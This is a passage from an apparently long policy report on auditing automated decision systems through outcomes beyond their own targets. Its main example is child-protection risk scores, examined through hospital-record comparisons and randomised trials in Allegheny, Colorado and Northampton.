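Critics of the apps want stronger proof before insurers pay. In *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), AOK-Bundesverband, a large group of insurers, demands the same standard of evidence as for other insured treatments and an end to the trial period. Peter Kolominsky-Rabas, a professor quoted by the science news service idw, questions whether people who pay into the insurance system should spend large sums on apps that don't work well enough.

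The makers and insurers are right that the new figures can't prove benefit, but the claim that nobody will learn anything from them is exaggerated. A patient choosing between two apps for back pain would want to know that half the users of one gave up within a month.

The cost also looks modest. The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's draft *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2024) estimates that the whole industry would pay €183,000 to set up and €57,000 a year, and the regulator €79,000 a year. Together, the yearly costs are less than 0.1% of the more than €170 million that insurers spent on the apps in 2025. Patients would spend another 35,000 hours a year answering questions. The true cost may be higher, because the ministry later changed parts of the plan and Covington expects the work to take significant resources.

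The German rules go beyond counting how much people use an app, but they cover only the health problem the app is supposed to treat. They don't cover, for example, whether somebody with depression put off seeing a therapist because they already had an app. Insurers could study this by comparing users' therapy, sick leave and hospital stays with those of similar patients who never had the app.

### Who picks the measures elsewhere

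Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider may have to measure more than accuracy. But the article does not list any outcomes to measure, and the provider writes the monitoring plan.

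For a system like the benefits office's, the vendor would choose what to monitor, but the office and the courts hold the records that show who lost their home. The Act also requires the office to monitor the system, but according to the vendor's instructions. A public body that wants to track evictions should therefore put that in the contract.

Article 72 will have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

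American bank regulators have been asking for checks on models for much longer. In guidance first issued in 2011 and revised in 2026, they tell banks to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes, such as predicted loan defaults with real ones, and to have people who did not build the model challenge it. Any operator would do well to copy the independent challenge, but the guidance is mainly meant to protect the bank. It does not cover whether people refused a loan turned to a more expensive lender. Separate laws forbid discrimination in lending.

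The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comments in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in everyday use, including how to detect declines. The request created no new duties. Manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports provide a check on outcomes beyond accuracy, but they depend on somebody suspecting the device. If a device that reads scans misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients, each case can look like bad luck and go unreported.

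NIST, the American standards agency, can't require anything of most operators. Its voluntary risk framework encourages organisations to consider harm to people and communities, but its report on monitoring leaves out broader effects on society.

| | Who picks the measures | Must they go beyond the system's own objective? |
|---|---|---|
| German health apps | Mostly the ministry | Only as far as satisfaction and the health problem treated |
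| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider | Not by name, though risks to health, safety and rights count |
| US bank guidance | The bank | No |
| FDA | Mostly the manufacturer | Only for reports of deaths and serious injuries |
| NIST | The organisation | No, it is voluntary |

None of them requires a regular search for outcomes that nobody has yet thought to measure.

### When the new measure becomes a target

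An outcome measure can stop being a good check once money depends on it (Goodhart's law). Germany's scheme for health apps may soon provide an example. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026) describes a proposed law that, from January 2027, would cut an app's price by the share of its users who quit in the first 28 days. If 30% quit, the insurer would pay 30% less.

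The makers' association objects that some patients reach their goal early and others stop because they go into hospital. The proposal would also give makers a reason to keep people opening an app that isn't helping them. Under the existing rules, a user counts as having quit a standard 90-day app after three weeks without using it. Someone who opens the app only on day 1 would therefore count as having quit around day 22. If a notification prompts them to open it again on day 15, the quitting date moves to around day 36, which could be too late to count.

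At the average negotiated price of €227, reducing the share who quit from 30% to 20% would raise the payment from about €159 to €182. A maker could earn that extra €23 by improving the app or by sending better-timed notifications, and the figures on quitting would not distinguish between the two.

One defence is to rotate the measures. The benefits office could publish a list of six, including evictions, rent arrears and moves into temporary housing, and draw two by lot after the year ends. An operator who had manipulated one of the six would have only a one-in-three chance of benefiting. Drawing lots also stops the auditor from picking the measures that make the system look worst. Rotation makes results harder to compare from year to year, so the office should also count evictions every year.

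It also helps if someone outside the audited agency holds the outcome records. A benefits office can't change a court's list of evictions, but it could still influence which applicants the auditor looks up. If staff persuaded struggling applicants to withdraw before the software scored them, those people would be missing from the comparison. The auditor should therefore follow everyone who applied, including those who withdrew.

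Neither defence helps when harm shifts to an outcome nobody is measuring. Suppose the office learns that evictions count against it and starts checking tenants' applications first. Evictions fall, but people living in hostels now wait a month for their money, and court records don't show what happens to them. A periodic goal-free review could find this if the reviewers spoke to hostel staff. The office could then add hostel residents' waiting times to the weekly checks.

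## A complete example: child-protection risk scores and hospital injuries

American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year. They don't have enough staff to visit every family, and workers often have only minutes to decide which reports to investigate. Some counties give workers a risk score to help them decide. These scores are a good example of a full audit because researchers have compared them with hospital records and tested them in randomised trials.

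Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county replaced the first version in December 2018, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein helped develop the tool, and Vaithianathan's research centre has since built similar ones for counties in Colorado. Each tool gives a child a score from 1 to 20.

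### Why the scores predict foster care

The agencies' public goal is to keep children safe, but no database records whether a child is safe at home. The tools instead predict whether the agency will remove the child and place them in foster care within two years. In the Colorado model, the chance of removal is less than 0.5% for a child with a score of 1 and 48% for a child with a score of 20.

The first version of Allegheny's tool also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county dropped this target because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, as its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). For example, a parent in a custody dispute might report the other parent every month.

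Removal is a more serious event, and agencies are supposed to use it only in extreme situations. It is also far more common than a child's death, so a model has enough cases to learn from.

The main objection is that the agency itself decides whom to remove, so a model trained on removals learns which children the agency took in the past, including any it took by mistake. Most of the Colorado model's predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection, so a groundless report can raise a family's score the next time somebody calls. Families who rely on public services also leave more records than families who can pay for a private therapist. American agencies investigate Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors, and so have more chances to remove them.

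The target also has selective labels. In the Colorado county that later hosted a trial, workers investigated only about 30% of reports, and a child nobody visits is unlikely to enter foster care, however dangerous the home is.

The developers reported an AUROC of 0.76 in Colorado and 0.72 in Allegheny, but these figures only measure how well the model predicts the agency's decisions. An auditor needs a record of harm from a source other than the agency.

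### Comparing the scores with hospital records

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) linked Allegheny's child-protection records to those of Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The study covered 47,305 children reported to the county between April 2010 and May 2016. The tool was not yet in use, so the researchers calculated the scores afterwards and no worker could have acted on them. They compared how often high-scoring and low-scoring children had gone to the hospital with an injury.

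| Children with a hospital visit, per 100 | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A copy of Vaithianathan and colleagues' abstract on Microsoft's website gives these rates per 1,000 children, which can't be right. The published margin of error on the 14.5 is about 1.4 either way. With roughly 2,400 children in the top 5%, that margin fits a rate of 14.5 per 100, whereas a rate of 14.5 per 1,000 would have a margin of nearly 5.

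The researchers used cancer as a negative control outcome, because maltreatment doesn't cause it. If high-scoring children had more recorded injuries only because they lived closer to the hospital, or because their records were easier to match, they should also have had more recorded cancer. The researchers found no link between the scores and cancer.

This check can't rule out every other explanation. Poor families may have both more official records and more accidents, so the score could predict injuries partly because it tracks poverty, and cancer rates would not reveal this. Families that the agency is watching may also take a child to hospital for a bruise that other families would treat at home. Cancer rates would not reveal this either, because almost any family would seek help for a child with cancer.

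The tenfold gap in abuse injuries is harder to attribute to accidents. But a doctor has to suspect abuse to record it, and may be quicker to suspect it if the agency already knows the family. The three kinds of injury have different weaknesses as evidence, and the scores predict all three, so it is fair to conclude that the scores contain information about danger to children and don't merely reflect the agency's habits.

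The scores are much less useful for picking out individual children. About 98 of every 100 children in the top 5% had no recorded abuse injury. The bottom half had one tenth the injury rate but ten times as many children, so each group had about the same number of injured children, roughly 47. A county that investigated only children with high scores would miss many of the children it most wants to protect.

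The hospital comparison also couldn't show whether giving workers the scores protects anyone, because all the children in it came to the county's attention before the tool was in use. Researchers needed a randomised trial to find that out.

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about six workers met to discuss new reports and decide which families to investigate. The researchers randomised families so that teams could see the risk score for some and not for others. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group, so the researchers could compare children over several months.

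The teams could ignore the score, and the law sometimes required them to. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and they could not investigate a family just because it scored 20. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where one was available.

The researchers linked the children to records from hospitals across the state. These were better than a single hospital's records because a family could move to another town without dropping out of the data. The tool's developers did not have access to these records. The analysis covered 4,681 children.

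Grimon and Mills combined the hospital results into a harm index:

1. For each child, they counted six kinds of hospital visit: urgent visits, injuries, emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or other substances, diagnoses of maltreatment, and assaults or self-harm.
2. They left out the first 30 days, because an investigator might send a child to a doctor and so cause a visit.
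3. They subtracted the control group's average from each count and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies between children.
4. They averaged the six results and rescaled the average so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Under this method, a rare event such as a diagnosis of maltreatment moves the index much more than an ordinary urgent visit does. That seems sensible for an index of maltreatment, but it also makes the result sensitive to a small number of children.

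In the February 2026 version, access to the tool lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, in the January 2025 version, children in the control group who went into foster care scored 0.34 higher on the index than those who didn't. Injury admissions, which include emergency room visits, fell by 21%, from about 16 per 100 children to 13 (*p* = 0.068). The plausible range for this change runs from a fall of about 44% to a rise of about 2%.

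The agency's own records would not have shown this apparent benefit. About 3.5% of children in the control group went into foster care, and about 61% were reported again. The tool made no clear difference to either figure. A county that judged the tool by foster care placements, the tool's own target, would probably have decided that it had no effect.

### Why the estimate fell from 29% to 21%

The January 2025 version of the paper gave a larger fall in injuries.

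| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the hospital analysis | 3,431 | 4,681 |
| Kinds of visit in the harm index | 5 | 6 |
| Change in the harm index | −0.061 | −0.050 |
| Change in injury admissions per 100 children | −6.0 (29%) | −3.4 (21%) |
| *p*-value for injuries | Below 0.05 | 0.068 |

The earlier hospital analysis included only children from the first year of the trial. Grimon and Mills had two reasonable arguments for this. The hospital records ended in June 2022, so they covered only a short period for children who joined late. And once the trial ended, workers could see scores for every family, including those in the control group. But the researchers' original plan did not mention excluding children who joined after the first year.

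Even if the tool had no effect on the other 1,250 children, adding them would have shrunk the estimated fall to 4.4 admissions per 100 children (6.0 × 3,431 ÷ 4,681), or about 27%. The new estimate was 3.4, so the added children seem to have had slightly more injuries with the tool than without it. This could easily be chance, and the hospital data also changed a little between the two versions. The later figure deserves more weight because it includes every child in the main sample and is closer to the original plan.

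Much of the benefit seems to come from a few badly harmed children. In the earlier version, 1.6% of the control group were in the worst 1% of the sample on the harm index, compared with about 0.5% of the children whose risk scores workers could see, a difference of about 20 children. Harm index values in that worst 1% ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged 5, reducing these children's share by 1.1 percentage points would lower the overall index by 0.055, almost the entire effect in that version.

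Preventing extreme harm to 20 children would be an excellent result for a tool that cost $250,000 to develop. But a result that depends on so few children could be quite different in another county. When the researchers counted only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the harm index fell by 0.038 with a standard error of 0.032, a drop that chance could easily produce.

### How closely the trial followed its plan

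The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish their plans for experiments, lists many primary outcomes. One line covers eight kinds of hospital or insurance claim over seven periods, or 56 outcomes. Others include the number of characters workers typed in their notes, the time taken to reach a decision, and pupils' test scores.

The researchers added details of the hospital analysis to their plan on 22 September 2022, six months after the trial ended. They had seen the codebooks that explain the hospital data but had not yet received the records, so they could not have picked outcomes to suit the results. The additions include injuries, preventable emergency visits and the cancer check. The plan did not say how to combine the outcomes, so the researchers created the harm index later.

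Grimon and Mills deal with this openly by listing their changes to the plan and reporting several versions of the index.

| How they measured harm | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the first 60 days | 0.027 |
| Main index, leaving out the first 30 days | 0.046 |
| Weighting the six counts differently | 0.050 |
| Including the first 30 days | 0.055 |
| Counting each visit once, even if it fits several categories | 0.100 |

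All of these versions point to less harm, so the evidence is fairly consistent. But whether it passes the usual 5% threshold depends on choices the researchers had not made in advance.

About a third of the 6,852 children the trial randomised and scored are missing from the analysis. Most of the exclusions were sensible. For example, 603 children had a sibling or other household member who was already in the trial, and 836 had reports that didn't go to a normal team meeting. An early software error also overwrote the group assignments of 238 children.

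An attempt to fix that error caused another. The software began assigning children with no recorded mother one at a time, then moved all the siblings into the group with scores if any of them had been assigned to it. Three siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of staying in the control group instead of one in two. The researchers corrected for family size, and the two groups looked similar on the characteristics they checked. These problems complicate the trial but don't give a strong reason to reject its result.

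The cancer check was much less informative than the one in Allegheny. The control group had about 0.3 cancer visits per 100 children, and Grimon and Mills calculate that the check had a statistical power of 9%, so it would have missed almost any problem. Better evidence that parents weren't avoiding hospitals is that workers investigated about the same share of families with and without the tool, so parents in both groups had similar reasons to fear going.

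### How workers used the scores

The tool seems to have helped workers make better choices among children with similar scores. Workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not.

The teams' notes give a possible explanation. Workers who had the tool were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to distinguish new concerns from old ones. Perhaps the score summarised the family's history and left the team more time to discuss the latest report. But any reminder to look at family history might have worked as well. Grimon and Mills can't rule this out, because they didn't test the score against a simple checklist. A county thinking of buying the tool should want that comparison, since a checklist would cost much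 less.

The results also give little support for requiring workers to follow the score. Among children who scored 20 and whom workers chose not to investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers did not have the tool and only about 0.1 above when they did. Once workers could see the scores, the high-scoring children they did not investigate were mostly not in unusual danger. A rule based on the score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

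Allegheny's guidelines are stricter and strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers' decisions there when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they couldn't see the correct one. They had also heard the caller's account, which the model did not use. An auditor who treated every override as a failure to use the tool properly would have counted these good decisions against the staff.

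### The Northampton County trial

A second trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, tested a score at a later stage, when supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors saw the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. People also made fewer new reports of maltreatment.

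These are real effects on what the agency did, but what they mean for children is less clear. If the score predicts foster care, and seeing it leads supervisors to place more high-scoring children there, the score will look more accurate whether or not those children needed to leave home.

The fall in new reports is better evidence of benefit, though part of it could occur simply because more children are placed in foster care. Suppose the agency places 20 of 100 high-risk children in foster care, and neighbours or teachers later report half of the 80 who stay at home, making 40 new reports. If the score leads the agency to place 30 children instead, and people still report half of the 70 at home, there will be 35. Reports fall by an eighth, although the children at home are no safer. The 10 extra children in foster care may be safer, or they may be worse off for being separated from their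 parents.

| | Colorado | Northampton |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams choosing whom to investigate | Supervisors overseeing cases |
| Foster care | No clear change | More for the highest-risk children |
| New reports | No clear change | Fewer |
| Hospital injuries | Probably fewer | Not among the main outcomes |

The two results don't contradict each other, because workers used the scores at different stages. Baron and colleagues could make their result much more informative by linking the same children to hospital records. If injuries also fell, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to how the agency counts reports.

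### Racial disparities

The Colorado trial's best-known claim about race is that the tool reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children with the same scores. Among children in the lower half of scores, the gap was about 43 points, and the tool removed almost all of it.

This would be an important result, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and the agency hadn't recorded a race for 29% of all children. The researchers had also planned to analyse the full range of scores from 1 to 20, and in that analysis the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. The same was true when they added race data from hospital records.

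The January 2025 version also reported that the tool halved the differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others. In the later version, none of the reductions for Black, Hispanic, female or low-income children is statistically significant when tested separately (*p* = 0.546 for Black children). The trial gives some reassurance that the tool did not make these differences much wider, but it can't show that the tool narrowed them.

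Other evidence is consistent with this. Grimon and Mills cite two roughly before-and-after studies from Allegheny, which found smaller racial gaps in the agency's decisions but less clear results for children's welfare. Baron and colleagues found no evidence of wider gaps in Northampton.

The developers' research centre reports that, in the Allegheny hospital comparison, the score is particularly sensitive to the danger facing White children, and suggests that the agency may be failing to protect them. The same pattern could mean that Black children receive high scores when they are in less danger, because the agency has investigated their families so often. The first explanation would justify investigating more White families, while the second would justify investigating fewer Black families. An auditor could start by comparing injury rates for Black and White children with the same score,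 as Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness at equal scores in their audit of care management.

### The developers' part in the research

The people who built these tools have produced much of the evidence about them. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein led the hospital comparison and also co-wrote one of the two Allegheny studies of racial gaps. Vaithianathan and Haim co-wrote the study of a large western county where a technical limitation kept scores from being shown at afternoon meetings.

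The Colorado trial is more independent, though not completely. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, and Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing paid for the project. But the trial was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, and the developers' centre ran the software that assigned families to groups.

These ties are no reason to dismiss the results. Few vendors risk publishing a comparison with hospital records, as these developers did, and Haim and Vaithianathan reported a small effect that faded. But developers also influence which questions researchers ask. Almost all of these studies test whether the tool finds children in danger, and very few examine how it affects families who have done nothing wrong.

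### What nobody has measured

About 37% of American children are the subject of an investigation before they turn 18. A parent under investigation may miss work, fall out with relatives or stop telling the doctor about problems at home. A stranger's questions may frighten a child, and removal can do lasting damage even when it is necessary. None of these effects is among the main results of either trial.

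The omission is explicit in the model Grimon and Mills use to explain their findings. Underestimating a child's risk leads to harm in this model, while overestimating it uses up the agency's time and money and may lead to a lawsuit. The model assumes that an unnecessary investigation does the child no harm. This keeps the mathematics simple, but an agency that assumed the same would have no reason to look for such harm.

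The tool didn't change the total number of investigations in Colorado, so it may not have increased the overall burden on families, but it did change which families workers visited. A survey of parents in both groups could show whether fewer of them felt the agency had treated them unfairly, and whether they would ask for help again.

Hospital records also show less about neglect than about violence. Workers recorded allegations of neglect for 77% of the children in the trial and of abuse for 43%. A child who is often hungry or left alone may never go to hospital. Grimon and Mills included preventable emergency visits as a possible sign of neglect, but the change in these visits was too small to distinguish from chance. They had hoped to use school records, which could have shown absences, but couldn't get access.

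Medical records can also be a poor guide to who has suffered maltreatment. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* tested models that used only claims from Medicaid, America's public insurance for people on low incomes, and found that their accuracy was low to moderate. Some children with no sign of abuse had records much like those of abused children. The paper also found that children whose records suggested maltreatment were more likely to visit an emergency department with an injury in the following year. Injuries are therefore reasonable for comparing large groups, but not for deciding whether a particular child has been abused.

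### Scoring the audit

| Step | What researchers and agencies have done | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the objective | Published the target and explained why it changed | Good |
| Find omitted outcomes | Looked at injuries but hardly at harm to families | Partial |
| Choose independent measures | Used several kinds of hospital visit, which say little about neglect | Good for violence, weak for neglect |
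| Obtain the data | Linked one hospital in Allegheny and every hospital in Colorado | Good |
| Estimate effects | Ran two randomised trials, one of them with an independent measure | Good design, uncertain result |
| Judge mixed results | Registered many outcomes but no single measure to decide the verdict | Weak |
| Keep measuring | Linked Allegheny's hospital records once and ended Colorado's control group in March 2022 | Weak |

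Few of the other systems covered here would score as well on the first five steps. This one scores worse on the later steps, which involve deciding what the results mean for the tool. Grimon and Mills estimate that preventing serious harm to 20 children would save the public $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. But they assume that every child who avoided the worst 1% of the harm index also avoided maltreatment, and they put no price on unnecessary investigations.

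On this evidence, the Colorado county has good reason to keep the tool, leave the final decision with its workers and repeat the hospital comparison every year. A county that is about to introduce a similar tool could go further by withholding the scores for a random half of families at first. If the true fall in injuries is 21%, a trial would need about 11,000 children for an 80% chance of confirming it, more than twice as many as the Colorado trial had. Three counties the size of the Colorado one could recruit enough children in a little over a year. They should name injuries as the primary outcome before the trial begins, and survey a random sample of the parents they investigate.
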